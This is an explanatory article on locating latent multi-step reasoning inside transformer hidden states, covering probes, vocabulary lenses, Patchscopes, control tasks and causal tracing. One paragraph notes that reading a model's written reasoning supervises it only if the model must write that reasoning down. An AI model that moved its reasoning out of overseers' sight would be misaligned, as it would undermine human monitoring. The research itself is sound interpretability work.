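# Interpreting latent reasoning: why layer-wise probes and causal mediation struggle to locate multi-step computation in hidden states

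## What is latent reasoning, and what would it mean to locate one of its steps?

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model carries out in its internal vectors without writing the steps as text. For example, to complete the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" step by step, a model must first identify the performer (John Lennon) and then that person's spouse (Yoko Ono). Only the second name appears in the output. The first, if the model computed it, exists as a pattern of numbers inside the network. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, try to find that pattern.

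The example comes from Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*. Researchers call each step from one entity to the next a hop, and they call the intermediate result, here John Lennon, the bridge entity. A question with k hops has the general form

eᵢ₊₁ = rᵢ(eᵢ), for i = 1 to k,

where e₁ is the entity in the prompt, each rᵢ is a relation such as "performer" or "spouse", and the last entity is the answer. In the example e₁ is Imagine, e₂ is John Lennon and e₃ is Yoko Ono. The same form covers arithmetic, with numbers in place of entities.

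A correct answer does not show that a model took both steps, because "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" may often occur together in the training text. Biran and colleagues therefore discarded prompts that a model could still answer with part of the prompt removed, as in "The spouse of Imagine is". *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter test, in which researchers fine-tuned models on invented facts that no earlier text could have connected. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. For real facts alone, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, when required to answer immediately, got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right. Models therefore do some multi-step reasoning internally, though not for every correct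 answer.

Researchers are interested in latent reasoning partly because of safety. People can supervise a model by reading its written reasoning only if the model needs to write that reasoning down, as the blog post *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning* points out. The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that researchers should by default study the path of a model's internal vectors rather than its chain of thought, the intermediate text it prints before its answer. Wang offers this as a working hypothesis with exceptions. In the paper's own comparisons, interventions on internal vectors did best on school arithmetic, but visible text mattered more where the task made the answer depend on a written plan, and extra computation mattered more in search-heavy mathematics.

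### The transformer as a grid of sites

A transformer, the usual design of a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 32 in Meta's Llama 3 8B and 80 in Llama 3 70B. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, also known as the MLP. The attention block moves information between token positions. For each position, it computes weights over the positions available to it and brings in a weighted mix of their information. The feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately.

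Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. If h(ℓ, t) is the hidden state, meaning the value of the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, then

h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + attention output + feed-forward output.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

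A site is one combination of layer and position. The Imagine prompt has eight words, so if each word is one token, a 32-layer model has 256 sites where John Lennon might be represented. The network's architecture rules out many of them. In language models of this kind, attention draws only on the current and earlier positions, and each block takes its input from the layer below. Within one pass through the network, the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t can therefore influence the one at layer ℓ′ and position t′ only if ℓ′ is greater than ℓ and t′ is at or after t.

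"Spouse" and "performer" both come before "Imagine" in the prompt, so the hidden states at those words cannot depend on which song is named. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025), which searched for bridge entities in small models, left such positions out of its results for this reason. The two positions that remain in the Imagine prompt are "Imagine" itself and the final word "is".

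The sum also complicates the search because, according to Elhage and colleagues, information that a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. A representation of John Lennon added at layer 5 could still be there at layer 25.

### Why dependent steps need depth

If a model must identify John Lennon before it can look up his spouse, the block that performs the second lookup must receive the result of the first from a lower block. A third lookup that depends on the second must happen in a still higher block, so a chain of k such steps needs at least k successive blocks. Extra token positions let the model do more work in parallel, but they don't reduce this minimum, because a later position can't use the result of a lookup until some block has produced it.

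Depth can therefore look like a time axis. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes written reasoning as unfolding horizontally, along the text, and layer-by-layer computation as unfolding vertically. This picture makes it natural to plot a measurement against layer number and read the plot from left to right as a history of the computation.

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, and they are not interchangeable. Each layer has its own weights, and these weights store the model's factual knowledge. If John Lennon emerges only at layer 20, the model can't use a fact about his marriage that it can retrieve only at layer 10. Biran and colleagues proposed this as a reason why models fail two-hop questions even when they answer each half correctly on its own.

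Yao and colleagues proved a version of the depth requirement. For a transformer with L layers, H attention heads (parallel units of the attention block) per layer, d numbers in each hidden state and p bits per number, there are sets of relations for which k-hop questions require

L ≥ k / (8pdH).

The proof treats the prompt as a message between two parties, one holding the relations, which come first in the sentence, and the other holding the entity. Later positions receive information about the relations only through the attention heads, which can carry at most 4LpdH bits. Those bits must specify the whole composed function, "spouse of the performer of". In the worst case, the number of possible composed functions grows so fast with k that L, or one of the other quantities, has to grow in proportion.

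The theorem assumes that the attention weights do not depend on the entity, and its bound is very loose. Yao and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 design, which has 768 numbers per hidden state and 12 heads. At 16 bits per number, the bound's denominator is about 1.2 million. The theorem therefore describes how depth scales but gives no useful minimum depth for a question with two or four hops.

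There are also problems in which k hops take far fewer than k layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task in which the prompt contains every link. The input is a string of letters, and each hop goes from a letter to the one just after its previous occurrence. The model must make k hops, starting from the last letter. They showed that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough. All positions can find their next link in parallel. Each position then combines its link with the one stored at the position it points to, which gives a jump of two links, and repeating this step gives jumps of four, then eight. Consistent with this result, their trained models handled chains of up to 4 hops with four layers, up to 8 with five and up to 16 with six.

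A position that jumps by one, two, four and eight links does not have to hold the third or fifth entity in the chain, so a search for every intermediate entity would look for steps the model did not take. Zhu and colleagues state that the number of latent steps scales linearly with the number of layers, but this is right only when each step cannot start until the previous one finishes. The Imagine question is closer to that case, because its facts are in the weights and not in the prompt. To avoid taking the steps in order, a model would have to merge "spouse" and "performer" into a single function before it had the entity. The proof by Yao and colleagues counts how much information must be transmitted to pass on such merged functions.

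### Three places where latent reasoning occurs

The discussion so far covers a single forward pass through the model's layers. Two other designs give the model more depth without written steps, and both change what counts as a site.

| Where the steps occur | What links one round of layers to the next | Layers available in sequence | What identifies a site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | Nothing; there is one round | L | Layer and position |
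| Continuous thoughts | The last hidden state becomes the next input | Up to (m + 1) × L, for m thoughts | Layer and position, including the positions of the thoughts |
| Repeated layers | A block of layers receives its own output again | The size of the block times the number of repetitions, plus any layers outside it | Repetition, layer and position |

A continuous thought is a vector that the model feeds back to itself in place of a written token, as in the systems Coconut and CODI. Ordinary chain of thought also feeds back the model's output, but first reduces the hidden state to a single token. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a token carries about 15 bits, compared with 40,960 bits for a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each. Because the feedback runs from the top layer to the bottom, information moves only upward within each pass but can move down between passes. Layer 3 at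 the second thought can depend on layer 30 at the first, so layer number alone no longer gives the order in which computations happen.

Recurrent-depth models such as Huginn pass their hidden states through the same layers several times before each output token. A layer number therefore doesn't identify a single step, since layer 3 runs once in every repetition. The design also eases, at least in principle, the problem of facts being stored in earlier layers than the ones where they are needed, because the shared weights make those facts available again on the next pass.

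### What "the step is at layer 12" can mean

Suppose a researcher reports that a model resolves "the performer of Imagine" at layer 12. The phrase can stand for any of three claims:

- John Lennon is decodable at layer 12. Some stated method of readout, for instance a probe (a small classifier trained to predict a value from a hidden state), recovers him from the hidden state there.
- The model uses John Lennon from layer 12. If an experimenter replaced him there with another musician, the answer would shift towards that musician's spouse.
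- The model computes John Lennon at layer 12. A block in that layer produces him from "Imagine" and "performer", and no lower layer had done so.

The distinction between the first two is established. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) draws it between all the information one could decode from a representation and the part that downstream computation actually decodes.

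A probe can decode a value at layer 12 that an earlier layer computed, because the residual stream preserves what earlier layers added. Probes can even decode values from an untrained network. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to report the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The textbook method computes Bᴰ, then N/Bᴰ, and so on. Probes recovered these intermediate values almost perfectly from the trained networks, and to a substantial degree from copies with random weights.

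The same experiment tested whether the outputs use what the probes can decode. The probes had decoded N/Bᴰ from the position that holds D. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions received from that position with material from a second problem. When the second problem had a different N or a different B, every answer stayed the same. When it had a different D, 99.84% of the answers switched to those of the second problem. The outputs were therefore taking only D from that position, even though the quotient was decodable there. This rules out one route in a small arithmetic model, but the quotient might still play some part elsewhere.

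In a large model, the gap can span many layers. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, looked for a different kind of hidden value in Llama 3.3 70B: how expert the model's conversation partner seemed. A probe read this value best at layer 8 of 80, with 79% accuracy against 25% by chance. Altering the value at layer 8 barely affected a measurement at the last layer (0.01 on a scale where 1 means the change carried through completely), while the same alteration at layer 36 scored 0.86. Some of that rise would be expected for any attribute, because a later change has fewer layers in which to fade. The data also came from only 28 synthetic dialogues.

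Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found that replacing some middle-layer hidden states in image models that count objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from those states. A probe may be too simple for how a value is encoded, or the value may be spread over several positions while the probe reads only one.

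A model may use a value present at a layer that did not compute it. Suppose layer 8 produces a representation of John Lennon at the word "Imagine", and attention carries it to the last position at layer 14. Replacing that representation at layer 12 will change the answer, even though layer 12 only left it in place. A layer may also compute a value that nothing later uses; *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such "leftover" information in hidden states.

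The claim about computation is the hardest of the three to establish. It requires evidence that the model did not represent John Lennon below layer 12, and a failed probe shows only that one readout method did not find such a representation. The computation may also not happen in a single layer. Wang's definition of the latent states that carry reasoning allows intermediate results to be distributed across layers and positions, and a model could build its representation of John Lennon gradually over layers 6 to 12.

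## How do probes and vocabulary lenses read a hidden state?

A hidden state consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret by eye. Researchers need a readout, a procedure that turns the numbers into a named value such as "John Lennon". A linear probe does this with a trained classifier. The logit lens, the tuned lens and Patchscopes reuse parts of the language model instead. They can give different answers about the same hidden state, because each method works only if the model encodes the value in a particular form.

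### Linear probes

To build a probe for one site, a researcher runs the model on many prompts, saves the hidden state h at that site each time, and labels it with the value that the probe should recover. The probe then computes

p = softmax(Wh + b).

W has one row of weights for each possible value. Multiplying a row by h and adding the matching entry of b gives that value a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b so that the correct value tends to get the highest probability, while the language model stays unchanged. The researcher tests the probe on new prompts, then trains and tests a new probe, with its own W and b, at each remaining layer.

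In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) used probes of this kind to track the single-digit answers to short Python programs through 16 language models. Accuracy at the best layer averaged 80% and ranged from 44% to 98%, depending on the model and the type of program.

A linear probe assumes a linear code, in which each value pushes the hidden state in its own direction. The result can depend on the exact form of this assumption. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 2B addition problems such as 327+471 and tried to read the first digit of the answer from the hidden state at the equals sign. A classifier like the one above reached about 92% accuracy in the last layers, but a regression probe, which computes a single number w·h + b and rounds it, failed at every layer.

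Both probes are linear, but the regression probe works only if the digits lie in order along a line. In Gemma's deeper layers they seem to lie around a circle, and no straight axis puts the points of a circle in order. The classifier can still tell the digits apart because each point on a circle is the furthest out in its own direction. Sun and colleagues would have found no trace of the digit anywhere if they had used only the regression probe.

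### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens takes the model's output layer, which normally receives only the last layer's hidden state, and applies it to an intermediate one:

p = softmax(U · norm(h)),

where norm is the rescaling that the model performs before its output layer and U is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. In effect, the lens sets everything that the later layers would add to h to zero. It needs no training and no labels. In the Imagine example, a researcher would check at each layer how high "John" ranks among the tokens.

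A vocabulary lens assumes that the model represents intermediate values in the same way as its output, and that one token can stand for each value. If the tokenizer splits "John Lennon" into two tokens, the lens can show only one of them at a time, and "John" could refer to many other people.

The assumption of a shared code may not hold. On GPT-2, the lens's predictions move fairly steadily towards the model's final output. But Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the lens worked poorly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often just the input token, so at "Imagine" it might return "Imagine". The lens was also biased towards some words regardless of the prompt. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average word distribution differed from the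 model's by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. A bridge entity could therefore rank highly because the lens is biased towards its name.

Belrose and colleagues attributed part of the problem to drift, since layers that are far apart can represent the same feature differently. Their tuned lens adds a translator for each layer:

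p = softmax(U · norm(Aₗh + bₗ)).

The matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ convert the representation at layer ℓ into the form that the output layer takes as input. Training brings p as close as possible to the model's final distribution, so this method needs no labels either. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth.

Belrose and colleagues argue that because the translator is trained to match the model's output rather than the correct answer, training doesn't push it to learn more than the model has learned. But this target also rewards the translator for anticipating the final answer, which makes an intermediate result, such as the bridge entity, harder to find. If a state that represents John Lennon tends to come before the output "Yoko", a translator that decodes the state as "Yoko" gets a better score than one that decodes it as "Lennon".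 The effect may be small, because such cases are rare in ordinary text.

### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, proposed letting the model describe its own hidden states in words. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the hidden state h(ℓ, i) at layer ℓ and position i.
2. If necessary, transform it with a function f.
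3. Start a second run on a target prompt, such as a list of names with descriptions that ends in a placeholder "x".
4. At layer ℓ* of this run, replace the hidden state of the placeholder with f(h(ℓ, i)), and let the model continue and generate text.

Both vocabulary lenses are special cases. They move the state to the last layer, where just the output layer is left to apply, and they differ only in f.

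A Patchscope can return a whole phrase. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the hidden state at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" from successive layers of Vicuna 13B and inserted it into a prompt that asked for a description. The model produced "Country in the United Kingdom" from the layer 1 and 2 states, a description of a royal title from layer 4, and a description of Diana herself from layer 6. In four models, a Patchscope also predicted the model's next token better than both lenses from layer 10 upwards, though all three methods did badly in earlier layers.

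The main assumption is that the target prompt can use the transplanted state without adding an answer of its own. Chen and colleagues clearly violated this assumption when they moved states from the Python prompts into a prompt that contained only the question, because that prompt favoured the digit 1 before they inserted anything. Its most likely digit was typically about 15 times as probable as its least likely one. They corrected for this by running the prompt without a transplant and subtracting those scores.

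Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers above the insertion point can also supply information that the state did not hold. When they tested whether a company's chief executive could be read from the hidden state at the company's name, the Patchscope succeeded in 48% of cases. But given a prompt about the chief executive of "x", the model could look up that person after receiving the company. Similarly, a state that holds only John Lennon would yield Yoko Ono if the target prompt asked for a spouse. To search for Lennon, a researcher needs a prompt that asks only who "x" is.

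A linear probe scored 5% on the same task, but the comparison was uneven. A probe can choose only among values in its training set, and few companies share a chief executive.

### How a probe can compute a value that the model never computed

Additional computation is also possible inside a probe, even a linear one. Consider the problem (3 + 4) × 2, whose intermediate result is 7. Suppose that at layer 5 the model has only copied the first two numbers, a and b, into one hidden state. It stores a along a direction u and b along a direction v, where u and v have length 1 and are at right angles. No layer has added the numbers. Then

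h = au + bv, and (u + v) · h = a + b.

The sum is therefore linearly recoverable from its inputs. A classifier of the form softmax(Wh + b) can recover it too. For each possible sum k, let the row of W be k(u + v) and the offset −k²/2. The score for k is then

k(a + b) − k²/2,

which is highest when k equals a + b. With a = 3 and b = 4, the scores for 6, 7 and 8 are 24, 24.5 and 24, so the probe returns 7. It would be right for every pair of numbers, and a researcher could conclude that the model had computed the sum by layer 5. In fact the addition takes place in the probe's weights.

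Linear probes cannot compute every function of the values a hidden state stores. For example, if the state stores a and b separately, a linear probe cannot determine whether their sum is odd, because it adds a score for a to a score for b, and no threshold on that total separates odd sums from even ones. An MLP probe, which has its own hidden layer, can compute this.

For factual questions, memorisation is the bigger danger. If "Imagine" is recognisable in the hidden state and the training labels pair it with John Lennon, the probe can learn the pairing from the labels even if the language model never retrieved the performer.

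### Control tasks and other baselines

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015, when researchers trained classifiers on fixed word vectors, which they soon extended to hidden states. Early studies often took a probe's high accuracy as evidence that the model had learned a property, or even that the model used it. By 2018 researchers were also training probes on networks with random weights, and these probes did well enough to make high accuracy hard to interpret. Darade and Thorat's arithmetic experiment is a recent example of the same problem.

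*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) presents the best-known test for memorisation. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that identified parts of speech in ELMo, a language model that predates today's large transformers. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

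| Hidden states from | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | MLP | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The linear probe and the MLP probe were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the MLP probe could memorise nearly any labelling. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. The MLP probe also tended to label singular names such as "Environmental Systems" as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspected that it was detecting "proper noun" and "plural" separately and combining them itself.

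Layer 1 gave slightly higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity, possibly because words are easier to recognise in layer 1. A researcher who compares layers by accuracy alone may therefore be measuring how easily a probe can memorise at each layer.

For the Imagine question, a control task would assign each song a random musician. A researcher can also hold out values, for example by training a probe on some of Lennon's songs and testing it on others. A probe that has only memorised that "Imagine" goes with Lennon will fail on a song outside its training set.

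Control tasks also have limits. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words but are harder to design for whole sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that seemed unselective because it scored 74% on random tags, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode random labels. A hidden state that identifies a word also determines the word's random tag, so accuracy on the control task depends on the representation as well as the probe.

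*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether moving a hidden state from a written chain of thought into another run would succeed. Moving states from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The control probes therefore used labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

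None of these tests would reveal that the probe is adding 3 and 4 itself. The probe cannot learn a random label for each pair of numbers, so its selectivity is high, and it gives the right sum for pairs it has never seen. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. The addition example is an exception, at least if "encodes" means that the model has computed the value. Belinkov reports a related dispute, in which Pimentel and colleagues argued that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a state holds. By that standard, a state contains the sum as soon as it contains both inputs, which is true but doesn't help locate the addition.

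A better check is whether the same kind of probe can compute the answer from the inputs alone. Sun and colleagues found that probes could read the digits of both numbers at layer 5, with accuracies of 88% to 100%, but could read the answer well only in much deeper layers. If the probes had been doing the addition, they should have managed it at layer 5. This is good evidence that the probes weren't doing all of the addition themselves, though 560 training examples may have been too few for them to learn three-digit addition with carrying. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the answer that the model has already produced.

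Another baseline uses only the input text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states to predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. The probes got 94.0% of requests fully right, while a classifier given only which words occurred in the request got 83.3%. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the scores fell to 60.5% and 38.6%. The hidden states did provide information beyond which words occurred, but far less than one would infer from the 94.0% alone.

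This comparison matters most when the prompt already contains the label. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained probes to identify, among other things, whether a written step of a school arithmetic problem used addition, subtraction or multiplication. The step often includes the operator, so a probe might only be detecting that symbol.

### The earliest layer at which a value is decodable

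Many studies reduce a set of layer-by-layer readings to one number, the earliest layer at which the readout gives the correct value:

first layer = min { ℓ : the readout at layer ℓ is correct }.

Chen and colleagues use this statistic to mark when an answer becomes available. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay* similarly takes high probe accuracy as a sign of early encoding. But the statistic depends heavily on the readout. In one GPT-Neo-2.7B example, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave sensible predictions from the same model's hidden states at much earlier layers. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Chen and colleagues' probes first decoded the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the probe and the transplant method were both right.

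The statistic also gives a readout many chances to be right by luck. Suppose that a readout falsely reports John Lennon 1% of the time, and that a researcher tries it at 32 layers and three token positions. That makes 96 attempts. If they are independent, the probability of at least one false hit is

1 − 0.99⁹⁶ ≈ 0.62.

A minimum is especially sensitive to such errors because one early false hit overrides every later reading. Suppose the value first becomes readable at layer 20 and the readout always finds it from that layer on. The 57 attempts at lower layers would produce at least one false hit in 44% of prompts, and the average first layer with a hit would be about 15.

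Real attempts are not independent, because neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream. False hits therefore tend to come in runs, and the overall rate will usually be below 62%. A researcher can measure that rate by running the same search for a musician unconnected to the prompt.

The error rate in practice can be far above 1%. Guessing among ten digits is right about 10% of the time, so over 28 independent layers it would produce at least one correct answer for 95% of programs. Chen and colleagues took several precautions against such false hits. They gave their probes an eleventh option, "not a single digit", which they trained on programs with longer answers. This probably helps only a little, since a probe with no information should choose that option about as rarely as any one digit. They also repeated the analysis requiring the probe to be right at two or three layers in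 a row, and their main findings held. This check is stronger, although runs of false hits can pass it too.

Some comparisons give one method more chances than another. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a Patchscope to help Vicuna 13B answer two-hop questions that it often got wrong even though it could state each fact on its own. With the Patchscope, the model answered 50% of 46 questions correctly, compared with about 20% without it. But they counted a question as solved if any combination of source layer and target layer led to the answer within 20 tokens. Vicuna 13B has 40 layers, so each question had up to 1,600 attempts, while the unaided model had one. The result, which they present as a proof of concept, shows that a suitable pair of layers often exists, but not that anyone could pick that pair without knowing the answer.

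A different bias arises when the readout never finds the value for some prompts. These prompts have no first readable layer, so researchers usually leave them out of the average. For example, a value that would need 40 layers to become readable in a 32-layer model is left out, which makes the average earlier than it should be.

Chen and colleagues' figures for arithmetic programs show the effect. Among all programs in which the probe found the answer, it first did so at an average of 19.0% of the model's depth. In the programs where the probe and the transplant method were eventually both right, this first happened at an average depth of 45.0%, 30.1 percentage points after the probe's first hit. The probe's first hit in these programs therefore came at an average depth of 14.9%, which means it came later, on average, in the programs that dropped out.

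Such losses grow with difficulty. When Chen and colleagues increased the depth of function calls in programs from one to three, the share of programs for which both methods were right at the same layer, at any point in the model, fell from about 79% to 40%. An average over only that 40% could stay the same even if the typical program took many more layers to resolve. Plotting the share of all prompts decoded at or before each layer avoids this problem, because the failures keep the curve below 100%.

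## What does causal mediation measure, and when does it mislead?

Even if a probe can decode John Lennon from layer 12, the model may not use that information there. To test whether it does, researchers change something inside the model and see how the answer changes. They usually measure this effect with causal mediation analysis, a framework from medicine and the social sciences. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) applied it to language models.

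An example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl illustrates causal mediation. A drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In a language model, the input corresponds to the drug and the output to the disease. The mediator can be a neuron, an attention head or a hidden state.

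### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let x₀ and x₁ be two inputs. Let z(x) be the value that the mediator takes on input x, and let y(x, z) be the output when the input is x and an experimenter sets the mediator to z. Pearl's definitions, from 2001, are then

total effect = y(x₁, z(x₁)) − y(x₀, z(x₀)),

direct effect = y(x₁, z(x₀)) − y(x₀, z(x₀)),

indirect effect = y(x₀, z(x₁)) − y(x₀, z(x₀)).

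The total effect is the change in the output when the input changes and everything downstream changes with it. The direct effect is the change in the output when the input changes but the mediator keeps its old value. The indirect effect is the change in the output when the input stays the same but the mediator is set to the value it would have under the changed input.

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. For the prompt "The nurse said that", the model in their example gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They measured each effect as the relative change from the baseline ratio, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it has when the word is "man".

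In a drug trial, no patient can both take the drug and not take it, so researchers have to estimate these effects from groups. Vig and colleagues point out that a model doesn't have this limit, because an experimenter can run it on the same sentence under any combination of input and mediator. The effects are therefore exact for a given prompt, but it is harder to settle what they mean.

### Activation patching in two directions

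Activation patching applies these definitions to hidden states. An experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt, which it answers correctly, and on a corrupted prompt, such as one that names a different song. A third run combines the two in one of two ways.

- The experimenter can put a clean state into the corrupted run and see how much of the correct answer returns. With the corrupted prompt as x₀ and the clean prompt as x₁, this is exactly the indirect effect.
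- The experimenter can put a corrupted state into the clean run and see how much of the correct answer disappears. This measures y(x₁, z(x₁)) − y(x₁, z(x₀)), which is the total effect minus the direct effect.

Restoring a state tests whether it is enough to recover the answer when the rest of the input is corrupted. Corrupting a state tests whether the model needs it when the rest is intact. The two measurements agree only if the total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect. This is always true in a linear model, but a transformer isn't linear. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that it was approximately true for attention heads in GPT-2.

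### Causal tracing

The best-known use of patching is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to know where a model retrieves a fact such as the one that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown". The method needs three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt and the experimenter saves every hidden state.
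2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject, here "The Space Needle". The model usually loses the answer, "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, the subject is still noisy, but the experimenter resets the hidden state at one site to its clean value. The layers above then compute as usual.

The indirect effect of a site is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Researchers repeat the third run for every layer and position and plot the effects as a heatmap.

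Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, could complete. The noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% by 18.6 percentage points, which is the total effect. Two areas stood out. One was the last position of the prompt in the highest layers, as expected, because the model's output is computed from those states. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring only the layer 15 hidden state at that token recovered 8.7 points on average, or 47% of the total effect.

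The average hides some differences between individual cases. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the important states were at "Mitsubishi" rather than at the last word. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) describes an attempt to reproduce the averaged effects, which yielded a less stable pattern than Meng and colleagues had reported.

### What a heatmap over sites shows

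Restoring a hidden state restores everything that the layers below have written into it, as well as what the layer itself contributed. A high value on the map therefore doesn't establish that the model retrieves the fact at that layer.

In the earlier example, layer 8 produces John Lennon at the word "Imagine", and attention at layer 14 copies that information to the last position. The corrupted prompt names another song. If an experimenter restores the state at "Imagine" after layer 13, the last position receives John Lennon and the model recovers the original answer. If the experimenter restores it after layer 3, the state identifies only the song, but layer 8 then looks up the performer and the model still recovers the answer. The map would show a solid bar at "Imagine" from the bottom of the model to layer 13, and a second bar at "is" from layer 14 to the top. It would show where the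 model carries the information that the answer depends on, but not that layer 8 is where the song turns into the performer.

Real maps don't have a solid bar, partly because most subjects have several tokens. Restoring only "Needle" at the lowest layer gives the model one word of the name, while the others are still noisy. Restoring it at a deeper layer has more effect because attention has gathered more of the name at that token. A rise towards layer 15 can therefore reflect the model assembling the name as well as retrieving the fact.

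To get closer to where the fact is produced, an experimenter can restore the output of a single attention or feed-forward block and leave the rest of the stream corrupted. Meng and colleagues found that restoring one block generally had a negligible effect, so they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, the feed-forward blocks then recovered 6.6 points and the attention blocks 1.6. The feed-forward peak was centred on layer 17, but that measurement covered layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same solution for the same reason in models that generate text by filling in masked tokens.

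Meng and colleagues also ran a more specific test of what happens between two layers. They restored a hidden state at the last subject token but held the feed-forward blocks above it, at that token, at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers mostly kept theirs. This is better evidence than the heatmap because it shows that the effect of a low-layer state depends on the feed-forward blocks above it processing that state, and that they have already done so by the higher layers. The test still identifies a range of layers rather than a single one, and it concerns only one lookup. A two-hop question needs two lookups, and a restored state at "Imagine" may contain the song, the performer or both.

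### Two copies of an intermediate result

Patching one site at a time has a more basic limitation, which a toy example shows. Suppose a model represents John Lennon at two sites. Let a and b be 1 if the copy at that site is correct and 0 if it is corrupted, and let y be 1 if the model answers "Yoko Ono" and 0 otherwise. Both copies are correct in the clean run, where y is 1, and both are corrupted in the corrupted run, where y is 0, so the total effect is 1. The effect of each site depends on how the later layers combine the copies.

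| How the model uses the copies | Effect of restoring one copy | Sum for both sites | Effect of corrupting one copy | Sum for both sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either copy is enough | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| It needs both copies | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Each copy contributes half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

If either copy is enough, corrupting one has no effect because the model can use the other. A researcher who corrupts only one site at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though corrupting both would destroy the answer. Restoring one site at a time would miss both copies when the model needs them together, because restoring either one alone has no effect.

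The sums go wrong in a regular way. Any such model with two copies has the form

y = αa + βb + γab,

where γ measures how the copies interact. The total effect is α + β + γ. Restoring one copy at a time gives α and β, which add up to the total effect minus γ. Corrupting one at a time gives α + γ and β + γ, which add up to the total effect plus γ. Half the difference between the two sums is therefore γ. It is −1 when either copy is enough and 1 when the model needs both. By patching in both directions, a researcher can detect an interaction that neither direction reveals alone.

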